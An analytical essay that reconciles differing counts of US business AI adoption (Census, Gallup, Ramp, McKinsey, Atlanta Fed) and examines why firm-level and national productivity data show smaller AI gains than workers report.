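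Under the old wording, 10% of businesses reported using AI in the second half of October 2025, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). A few weeks later, the figure under the new wording was 17%. The old series had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, so almost all of the jump must come from the change in wording. A chart that joins the two series would greatly overstate how fast adoption grew.

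The size of the jump varied by industry. Allen reports that the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, which means it went from about 5% to 12%. In professional services, such as law and consulting, it rose by 10.6 points but only 47%, from about 23% to 33%. The larger point increase in professional services makes sense because a consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing the service the client pays for, while most uses of a chatbot in a factory are in the office.

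Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill payment software, had complained for nearly a year that the official figures were too low. Its article *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the low figures to the old survey question and contrasts the official rates of 3% to 9% with 46.6% in Ramp's own payment data. Ramp's criticism of the question was fair, but broadening it added only seven or eight percentage points, about a fifth of the gap between the two sources, so wording was not the main reason for the gap.

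Census changed the question again on October 19, 2026. After an executive order on the government's terminology, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the unfamiliar term would affect the answers. Some owners might hesitate to call an email assistant super intelligence. But the new version also has a longer and more concrete list of examples, including forecasting, pricing and customer service, which could prompt more people to say yes.

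The new wording has made little visible difference so far. The first two surveys to use it put adoption at 24.2% and 25.0%, compared with 24.6% just before. Because Census rotates its panels, each result is best compared with the one from 12 weeks earlier, which covered the same group of firms. Measured that way, adoption grew by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two reworded surveys, and by 2.1 and 3.1 points in the two before them. Either the wording had too small an effect to see, or the effects of the odd name and the better examples cancelled out.

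### Large firms and small firms

The national figure mostly describes small businesses, because nearly all businesses are small. The next table combines Willison's averages of the six Census surveys up to October 4, 2026 with Allen's figures on how firms and jobs are distributed.

| Employees at the firm | Firms that use AI | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 21% to 24% | 95% | 26.6% |
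| 50 to 99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

Fewer than one in a hundred firms have 250 or more employees, but these firms provide more than half of the jobs and are nearly twice as likely to use AI as the smallest firms. AI use doesn't rise steadily with firm size, since firms with one to four employees (23.3%) are slightly ahead of those with five to nine (21.1%). Bonney and colleagues call this pattern a J shape. An owner with two assistants can start using AI immediately, while a firm of eight has more people to persuade and still no technology department.

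AI use rose later among small firms than among larger ones. The Census Bureau found that it increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms. Fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI during that period, but the average for this group had passed 23% by early October.

In September 2025, the investment company Apollo circulated a chart of Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Under the old wording, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Willison updated the chart in November 2026 and found that these firms' rate under the new wording had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7%, so the 2025 decline was either noise or very brief.

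### How 18% and 32% can describe the same businesses

Census can also weight each firm by its number of workers, which gives an *employment-weighted rate* of adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026), the working paper behind the poster, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that the employment-weighted rate was 32%.

In a hypothetical group of ten firms with 200 workers, nine firms have 17 workers each and the tenth has 47. If the large firm and one of the small ones use AI, 20% of the firms have adopted it, but those two firms employ 64 of the 200 workers, or 32%. A survey of owners would therefore find 20% adoption, while a survey asking workers about their employer would find 32%, provided every worker knew the answer.

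The share of workers who use AI is a third measure. Suppose that 40 of the 64 people at the two adopting firms use it, and that 30 people at the other eight firms use a chatbot on their own. Then 70 of the 200 workers, or 35%, are users. That is three points more than the 32% who work at adopting firms, the same kind of gap that Gallup finds, even though more than a third of the staff at those firms don't use AI.

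Most of the difference between the Census and Gallup figures arises because Census counts firms rather than jobs. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 38% of employees Gallup surveyed said their organization had adopted AI, 20 points above the Census share of firms. Weighting the Census figure by jobs removes 14 of those points. Other differences between the surveys are enough to account for the remaining six. Census asks about the last two weeks, while Gallup asks whether the organization has ever put AI in place. Gallup also includes people who work for governments and public schools, which are not businesses.

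Census has not published a weighted rate for the fall of 2026 in these reports, but weighting each group's adoption rate in the size table by its share of jobs gives a rough estimate of 34%. This is probably too low, because it treats an employer of 300 people like one of 30,000, and the biggest firms use AI most. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance even in the winter. If the weighted rate has grown as fast as the share of firms using AI, it is now about 44%, not far below Gallup's 49%.

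Gallup at one point confuses the share of employees with the share of organizations. Its tracking page correctly reports that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but a few lines later it states that "49% of U.S. organizations" have begun doing so. That is about twice the Census figure for businesses. Tech.co made the same kind of mistake with the 65% figure.

### AI use that firms do not report

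Census also asked firms whether their workers use AI in their tasks, regardless of whether the business uses it officially. Workers did so in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers who used AI even though the firm didn't report using it in a business function. The true share is higher, because Bonney and colleagues also found firms that had adopted AI but had no workers using it in their tasks, as might happen in a shop where software sets prices automatically.

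This is the best evidence from employers that some businesses lag behind their workers, and it probably understates how many do. According to Allen, about 41% of US workers said in the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI for their job. Census found that firms where anyone uses AI also account for 41% of jobs. Both results could be exactly right only if practically every employee at those firms used AI, which is not believable. Some of the mismatch could come from the self-employed and public employees, whom Census leaves out. The more likely explanation for much of it is that the person answering for the firm doesn't know about all the AI that colleagues use.

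Allen doubts that such hidden use is still a major reason the surveys differ, because executives in another survey report very high adoption. That is a fair point about those executives, who were asked to think about seven kinds of AI, but it doesn't show that whoever completes the Census form is as well informed.

European data suggest that workers and firms nonetheless give broadly consistent accounts. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares a face-to-face survey of workers with a survey of businesses in 31 countries, both from 2024. Countries where more firms reported AI also had more workers using generative AI, with a correlation of 0.87. The result was almost the same across 303 combinations of industry and country. Slovenia was an exception, with a similar share of firms adopting AI to Germany's but only around half the rate of worker use. In a few industries, use among workers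 was well above adoption by firms, which fits the idea that workers had started using AI on their own. The high correlation means that the two surveys rank places similarly, but they could still disagree on the level of AI use. A firm survey could miss half of all AI use everywhere and still produce the same ranking.

### Why other counts run higher

Several widely quoted counts are far above 25%. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares two of them with the Census figure and warns against treating the figures as measurements of the same quantity. They cover different businesses and define adoption differently.

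| Count | Result | Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Why it is higher than Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, early October 2026 | 25% of firms | A national sample of businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | – |
| Ramp AI Index, September 2026 | 56% of Ramp's business customers | More than 85,000 businesses that make payments through Ramp | Any payment for an AI product during the month | Customers of a financial software company are not typical firms |
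| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 69% of firms surveyed, or 78% weighted by employment | 1,032 US executives, mostly at firms with 50 or more employees | Use of any of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning | Larger firms and a much broader definition |
| McKinsey survey, May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% of respondents | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function | Very large organizations, where one department is enough |

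Ramp's index is based on payments the company can see, so it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or interpretation. It misses free tools and AI built into other software, so it could undercount AI use even among Ramp's customers. Its main limit is that it covers only businesses that use Ramp. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overlooks this in its opening summary, which says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September.

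The index also counts a firm no matter how little it pays for AI. The technology news site TechInformed reported that the median adopter in Ramp's data spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% of adopters was $7,401. At those rates, a firm with 50 employees would spend $600 or about $370,000 a month, and would count once either way. The index was 56% in both July and September, although the Census rate rose by about two points over those months. Adoption among Ramp's customers may have leveled off temporarily while more typical firms were still catching up. Ramp customers' total spending on AI continued to rise slightly, by 1.65% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

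The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, is harder to reconcile with the Census figure. Allen attributes most of the difference to the mix of firms and to weighting by employment. Only 38% of the firms in the Atlanta sample have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of all US firms. But in the Census working paper, which came out a month after Allen's note, weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%. The Atlanta survey's weighted figure is 78%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%.

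The definition of AI explains another large part of the gap. An executive whose warehouse has robots or whose bank screens transactions with machine learning will say yes in the Atlanta survey, even if nobody at the firm has used a chatbot. Narrowing the question to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, lowers the weighted figure from 78% to 54%, which still leaves a gap of 22 points. Senior executives may know more about their firm's AI than the person who completes a Census form, and Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to say they use it. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, which includes the Atlanta responses, found that a similar share of firms, 69%, used AI across four countries.

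McKinsey's figure is the least informative about the typical business. The consulting firm weights answers by each country's share of the world economy, but that does not make the respondents typical of organizations in their country. Somebody in a company with 20,000 employees and a dozen departments almost certainly uses AI, even if most of its departments do not. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, described in *AI at work but not at scale*, 88% of respondents said their organization used AI, but only 7% said it had been fully scaled across the organization.

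Adoption rates are lower under stricter definitions, even among the biggest companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* counts a company only if it has integrated AI deeply into its processes or uses it to produce goods or deliver services. In 2025, 21% of America's largest listed companies met that test. Most adopters in the Census survey would fail it, too. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used AI in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

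### Comparing businesses with their workers

The Census figure of about 25% is the right one for the share of American businesses that use AI. Gallup's 49% is better for the share of employees whose employer has adopted it, though a fifth of employees don't know whether theirs has. Allen regards the Atlanta survey as a good upper bound on how many people could have access to AI at work. Ramp's index is useful for tracking what companies buy, and McKinsey's survey for tracking what managers at large organizations report.

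None of these choices settles whether businesses lag behind their workers in using AI, because that comparison needs two figures with the same base. The figures of 53% of workers and 25% of businesses are both accurate, but most of the 28-point gap between them exists only because one counts people and the other counts firms. Gallup's two series share a base and show a gap of four points. The weighted Census figures for the previous winter show a gap of nine points, close to the eight or nine in Gallup's surveys at the time.

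Even nine points accounts for only a minority of non-adopting businesses. That winter, 82 of every 100 firms had not adopted AI, but only 23 of every 100 had workers known to use it. So at least 59 of the 82 had no workers using AI, as far as the respondent knew. A roofing company or hair salon in this group may be missing an opportunity, but its staff have not started using AI before the business has.

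## Whether firms see the productivity their workers report

Businesses can also lag by having AI but getting little out of it. Most executives say AI has not changed their firm's productivity so far, but their answers are also estimates, and a small gain is easy to miss in a firm's accounts. A McKinsey survey is better evidence of a real gap, because most respondents said AI had made them more productive, but most of the same group did not credit it with raising profits. The most likely reasons are that the gains are small and that firms have turned little of the saved time into extra sales or lower costs.

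### "Improved" and "transformed"

In February 2026, 12% of employees at AI-adopting organizations strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done there, and 14% did in May. On its tracking page, Gallup compares the 14% with the 65% and concludes that for most workers AI improves productivity within existing workflows without reinventing them.

That may be true, but the two percentages exaggerate the contrast because Gallup included "somewhat positive" answers in the 65% and only the strongest answer in the 14%. The 51-point gap in May shrinks to three points when only the strongest answers are compared: 17% called AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive, and 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed work.

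"Transformed" also implies a bigger change than "improved", and the question is about the whole organization. An accountant who uses AI to close the monthly books a day earlier has become more productive, even if the department otherwise runs as before. Many employees also see only a small part of their organization. A nurse can judge what has changed on the ward but probably not in the billing office.

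Organizations with AI seem to be changing faster than others. Kemp found that in February, 27% of their employees reported a great deal of disruptive change at work over the previous 12 months, compared with 17% at organizations without AI. AI may not be the cause, because large employers are more likely to adopt it and may also reorganize more often.

### The survey of nearly 6,000 executives

The main evidence from firms is *Firm Data on AI*, which combines four surveys of senior executives run with the help of the US, British and German central banks and an Australian university. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" at each executive's firm over the past three years. Executives could choose a large gain (more than 5%), a small gain, no effect, a small loss or a large loss.

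Overall, 89% chose no effect. The share was 91% in the United States and Germany, 89% in Britain and 79% in Australia. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each large change as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, which gave a gain of 0.29% over three years. The average would be about the same if the remaining 11% had all reported a small gain.

Some of the 89% of firms that reported no effect did not use AI. Only 69% of all the firms used it, so if all the others answered "no effect", about one in six of the firms using AI reported an effect. In the United States, where 78% used AI and 9% reported an effect, the share was about one in nine on the same assumption. Counting only the firms that used AI makes the comparison with Gallup's 65% fairer, but both shares are still well below that figure.

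The executives' answers, like the workers', are estimates. An executive can look up sales per employee, but has to guess what the figure would have been without AI. At a firm with 200 employees and $40 million in sales, a 1% gain would be worth $400,000, and winning or losing one big customer could easily move sales by more than that. The executive would have little reason to credit AI and would probably choose "no effect". If AI had raised productivity by 1% at every American firm whose executives chose "no effect", the true US average would be about 1.2%, instead of the reported figure of less than 0.3%.

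Yotzov and colleagues have some reason to trust these executives. The researchers recruited most of them by telephone or from official business registers and paid none of those in the US and British panels, which discourages impostors. Over the past decade, the executives' reports of sales and hiring have tracked national statistics. But this shows only that they know their own sales, which is much easier than knowing how much of a change in sales is due to AI.

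The researchers asked about 3,000 US employees the same questions in December 2025. Employees were more positive than executives about AI's past effect on their employer's sales per worker, but they expected a smaller future gain, 0.9% over three years compared with about 2.3% for US executives. Employees are therefore not consistently more positive about AI than executives. They may see benefits in their own work that do not appear in the firm's sales, or they may know too little about those sales to judge.

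Across the four countries, executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year. Sixty percent still expected no effect, while 25% expected a small gain and 12% a large one.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact. In March they changed this to nine in ten, but the result may have moved less than the wording suggests, since 89% is also over 80%. The 1.4% forecast stayed the same, and the current abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website still gives the March figures.

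### Larger gains in a survey of finance chiefs

Another survey of American executives produced a much higher estimate. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, they credited investment in AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The 2025 gain alone is at least six times the gain US executives in the other survey reported over three years.

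The type of firm is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since both surveys cover many industries and firm sizes. The wording might, because asking about the return on an investment invites a finance chief to think of projects that the firm paid for and had to justify. The typical project was small, however. The median firm had revenue of $46 million and planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of that revenue.

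Baslandze and colleagues found the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services. They also found that firms were mostly earning more revenue from the same labor and equipment, which they link to innovation and demand. If so, some of the benefit comes from new products and customers, and workers asked only about hours saved would not report it.

Together, the two surveys show how uncertain executives' estimates are. Both put the average effect above zero and below 2%. Neither supports the idea that AI has already made the typical firm dramatically more productive. But the finance chiefs' answers are a reason not to read "89% saw no effect" as proof that nothing has happened.

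### McKinsey's survey of people and profits

Gallup surveyed employees and Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, which could explain some of the gap between their results. McKinsey's 2026 survey largely avoids this problem because respondents answered questions about both their own productivity and their organization's profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes).

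The 80% covers only people who use AI in their own work, 1,490 of the 1,719 respondents. That still leaves a large overlap. About 1,190 people reported a personal gain, and at most about 640 reported an effect on profit. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, some 550 people credited AI with making them more productive but not with raising profits. (These counts are approximate because McKinsey weights its percentages by country, and some of the 550 may simply not have known about profits.)

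This is also not a disagreement between staff and bosses, because nearly three-quarters of the AI users were executives or senior managers, and the share reporting a personal gain was similar at every level. Many of the people who found AI useful in their own work were therefore well placed to know whether it had helped the company.

A firm can become more productive without becoming more profitable. It may pass the gains on through lower prices or higher pay, and it has to pay for the AI. One in five respondents said that running costs had led their organization to limit its use of AI, and 28% said AI took up more than a tenth of the budget for information and communication technology.

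Some respondents do report savings in individual departments. Among those whose organizations use AI in supply chain management, about 41% said it had cut costs there in the past year. The share was 38% for service operations, such as customer support. A saving in one department can be too small to show in the company's overall profits, or higher spending elsewhere can cancel it out.

The 37% can't be used to estimate the share of American businesses that profit from AI, because McKinsey's respondents come from many countries and often from very large organizations. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, and two of the report's authors lead its division for that work. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that organizations must transform themselves rather than just adopt tools, which is the kind of work McKinsey sells. This interest is a reason to be skeptical of the advice. The gap between the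 two percentages is more credible, because if McKinsey's respondents tended to favor AI, that should have raised both.

### The claim that 95 percent of organizations saw no return

People Results' *Gallup State of the Global Workplace 2026* (2026) quotes the introduction to Gallup's global report by Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, which cites an MIT finding that 95% of organizations "have seen zero measurable impact on profits". The introduction also cites the 12% who say AI has transformed work and the 89% of executives who see no effect on productivity.

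The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease and colleagues published in July 2025 through NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The summary reproduced in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* mixes figures for organizations and pilots, or trial projects. It gives 95% as the share of organizations getting no return, then 5% as the share of pilots earning millions. A company can run ten pilots and make money on one, so a 95% failure rate for pilots would not mean that 95% of companies had failed.

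The claim is based on how far organizations had got with AI systems built for particular tasks. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organizations had evaluated such a system, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. So 80% had never run a pilot, and half of those had never evaluated a system. Among the organizations that ran a pilot, the success rate by this standard was 25%, not 5%.

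General-purpose tools did much better. More than 80% of organizations had explored or piloted products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, and about 40% had deployed them. Most of Gallup's AI users probably have tools of this kind. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), from the technology research firm Futuriom, makes a similar criticism, arguing that a careful reader would struggle to get a 95% failure rate out of the MIT report.

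Some systems that reach production and are used every day still lose money. An organization can also benefit from a chatbot without measuring the benefit, and "no measurable impact" often means that nobody measured it. In August 2025, investors sold technology shares because they took the 95% figure as a verdict on AI as a whole, which Fortune (2025) pointed out was not quite what the research had found.

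The 95% figure therefore adds little to the evidence from the executive surveys and should carry less weight than they do. It is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 37%, even allowing for the year between the two figures and McKinsey's unusual sample.

### Small gains and unconverted time

Leaving aside the 95% figure, fewer survey respondents report an effect when asked about the whole firm rather than their own work, and when the standard for what counts as an effect is stricter.

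| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI improved their own productivity | AI users (McKinsey) | 80% |
| AI improved their own productivity | Employees at AI-adopting organizations (Gallup) | 65% |
| AI added something to operating profit | McKinsey's respondents | 37% |
| AI has transformed how work gets done | Employees at AI-adopting organizations (Gallup) | 14% |
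| AI changed sales per employee over three years | Executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | 11% |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has had a significant impact | McKinsey's respondents | 6% |

The simplest explanation is that the gains are real but too small for a firm to notice. Workers' estimates imply that AI saves 2.2% of US working hours. If half of that time goes into extra output, productivity rises by about 1%, which a firm could easily miss among the other things that affect its sales over three years. If so, the workers and the executives are both answering honestly and are both roughly right.

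Small savings should be easier to see in profits, however, because profit is a small part of sales. Suppose a company has $100 million in sales, a payroll of $30 million and an operating profit of $10 million. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours and the company cuts its payroll by the same proportion, its profit rises by $660,000, or 6.6%, before the cost of the AI. But if the company keeps all its staff and sells no more than before, its profit falls by the cost of the AI.

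Most firms seem closer to the second case. More than 90% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* said that AI had not changed how many people they employ. In McKinsey's survey, only 14% of respondents at organizations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. The largest employers may be an exception. Kemp found that at organizations with 10,000 or more people, 33% of employees reported staff cuts if the organization had adopted AI, compared with 23% if it had not. Kemp's figures do not show whether AI was the reason for the cuts.

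A firm that keeps its staff can still gain by producing and selling more, but only if AI saves time on the tasks that were holding up the work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, gives the example of a meeting that two people still have to schedule and attend, however fast AI drafts the documents for it.

### Reorganizing work

Gallup and McKinsey both favor the explanation that firms have added AI to old ways of working. As evidence, McKinsey compares 92 "high performers", the 6% in the last row of the table, with everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers said their organization had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, versus a quarter of the others.

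Redesign looks less powerful when we compare organizations that redesigned workflows with those that did not. Three-quarters of the 92 high performers is about 68 respondents, and a quarter of the other 1,429 is about 357. So roughly 425 respondents worked at organizations that had redesigned workflows, and 16% of them were high performers, compared with about 2% of respondents at organizations that had not. Redesign is associated with a much better chance of a large return, but about five out of six organizations that did it were not high performers.

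Even the difference between 16% and 2% could mislead. A company that makes money from its first AI projects has the reason and the funds to redesign more of its work, so success may come before redesign. Companies also qualify as high performers based on their own estimates of how much AI adds to profit, and a manager who led an expensive redesign has a motive to estimate generously. Redesign could plausibly help, as the example of the meeting shows, but McKinsey's figures don't establish how much a typical firm would gain.

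### Waiting for the gains

Some economists think firms will see the gains from AI but need more time. Electric motors took several decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings, retrain workers and reorder the work. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived in the late 1990s.

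Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, looked for signs of such a delay in what companies tell investors. Lichtenberg reports that they used an AI model to sort sentences from about 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives at 5,198 US companies discussed results between 2000 and 2025. By the end of 2025, AI came up in about 15% of remarks on productivity, but about 95% of the remarks on AI and productivity concerned gains that executives expected in the future.

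Executives on these calls want investors to be optimistic, so their forecasts are weak evidence. Kalyani points out that the companies that talk up AI are also investing more, which suggests that the executives believe their forecasts, but they could still be wrong. The share of remarks about the future has hardly moved from 95% since 2023. If the gains were only a year or two late, some of those expected in 2023 should have appeared by 2025, and that share should have fallen.

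McKinsey's respondents have overestimated AI's near-term effects before. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Results were the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. These figures concern jobs, not productivity, but they are a reason for caution about the 1.4% gain that executives expect in *Firm Data on AI*.

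The share of McKinsey's respondents who saw some effect on profit also stayed at about 37% between 2025 and 2026, although the share whose organizations were scaling up AI rose from 38% to 44%. One flat year is compatible with a long delay, but not with profits following quickly once a company expands its use of AI. Kalyani says new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread. AI may well spread faster, since it runs on computers firms already own and improves without firms having to rebuild anything. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* were also looking back on three years when the tools were mostly much weaker than those of late 2026.

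### Overestimates and falling prices

Workers may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the programmers in METR's first experiment did. This could explain why people report large savings that no firm can find. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the gains altogether, because activity logs in the Microsoft Copilot trial also showed less time spent on email. McKinsey's survey cannot show whether workers overestimate, because an executive might overestimate AI's effect on their own work, where there are no accounts to check, and still give a realistic answer about profits.

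Ozkan also suggests that AI may lower the value of whatever it makes easy to produce. A marketing agency that can make twice as many advertisements with the same staff can earn more, but if every agency can do this, they will compete on price, and sales per employee may end up where they started. Customers gain, and perhaps the economy does too, but no agency sees a benefit in its accounts. This would explain flat profits particularly well.

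Falling prices explain less about national productivity. Government statisticians adjust output for price changes, so twice as many advertisements at half the price should count as twice the output. The gain disappears only if the price indexes don't capture the fall, which is a real risk for services whose quality is hard to compare. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the *volume* of sales, which should also leave out price changes, although executives answering quickly may have thought of revenue.

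Of these explanations, small gains and unconverted time have the most support, because workers' own estimates are small and employment has held steady. If delay is also a cause, firms will convert more of that time later. Workers probably also overestimate their savings. The surveys can't show how much each cause contributes to the gap, because nobody has yet tracked the same hours from a worker's estimate to the firm's accounts.

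### National productivity in the third quarter of 2026

National productivity statistics don't rely on opinions, because the government divides its estimate of what businesses produced by the hours people worked. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), labor productivity in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing.

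An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual rise during the quarter was about 0.9%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the comparison with a year earlier is steadier. Productivity rose 2.1% over that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Growth over the past year was therefore no faster than the average for the cycle.

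These figures will change. The bureau published its estimate on November 5, and on November 25 the government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth by 0.9 percentage points (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*). More output from the same hours would mean higher productivity. The revision is also an annual rate for a single quarter, so it would add only about 0.2 points to the 2.1%.

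AI's expected contribution is small compared with such revisions. The share of US working hours that AI saves rose from 1.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. Even if workers had used all the additional time saved to produce more, AI would have added about 0.4 percentage points to the year's growth. A change of that size could come just as easily from better data, a shift of workers between industries, or new equipment.

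Economists disagree about whether the effect is already visible in the national data. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised productivity growth upward for much of 2024 and 2025. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took a big upward revision that month as a sign of gains from AI, having earlier seen none in the national data. But the bureau had left output unchanged and lowered its estimate of hours worked. The figures would look the same whether firms were using AI to produce the same amount with less labor or earlier estimates had counted too many hours. Ozkan, by contrast, sees no meaningful increase in the national data after allowing for firms' investment in equipment.

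The St. Louis Fed has estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. Its economists produced such estimates by putting workers' reported time savings, hours and wages into a model of the economy, so the figure is not independent confirmation of what workers say. It would be too high if workers overestimated the time they saved.

### Comparing industries

A better test is whether productivity has grown most in the industries where AI saves the most time. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) made this comparison in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the St. Louis Fed. They measured each industry's productivity growth against its pre-pandemic trend, which removes long-standing differences such as faster growth in software than in restaurants. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that industries with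 time savings one percentage point higher had productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above trend.

The correlation between industries' time savings and their productivity growth was only 0.32, so differences in time savings account for about a tenth of the differences in growth (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The growth associated with time savings is also too large to come from saved time alone. If workers save 1% of their hours and use them as productively as the rest, output per hour should rise by about 1%, not 2.7%. AI might bring other benefits, such as better products, but it is more likely that the industries that use AI heavily were also doing well for other reasons.

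Information services had the highest time savings in the St. Louis Fed's earlier data, at 2.6% of hours, and leisure and accommodation had the lowest, at 0.6%. These industries also differ in many other ways that affect productivity. Information companies invest heavily in software and can serve more customers with few extra staff, and some sell AI. A boom in demand for AI would raise their output per hour even if their own employees never used it. Hotels and restaurants recovered from the pandemic very differently, which could push their growth above or below its old trend. Bick and colleagues therefore call the pattern suggestive and warn against treating it as cause and effect.

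The Kansas City Fed reached a compatible result. It found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the shift in which industries were driving national productivity growth. A small group of industries accounted for most of the recent gains. Workers who report benefits from AI are spread across many more industries, so the national increase may be largely separate from the benefits they describe.
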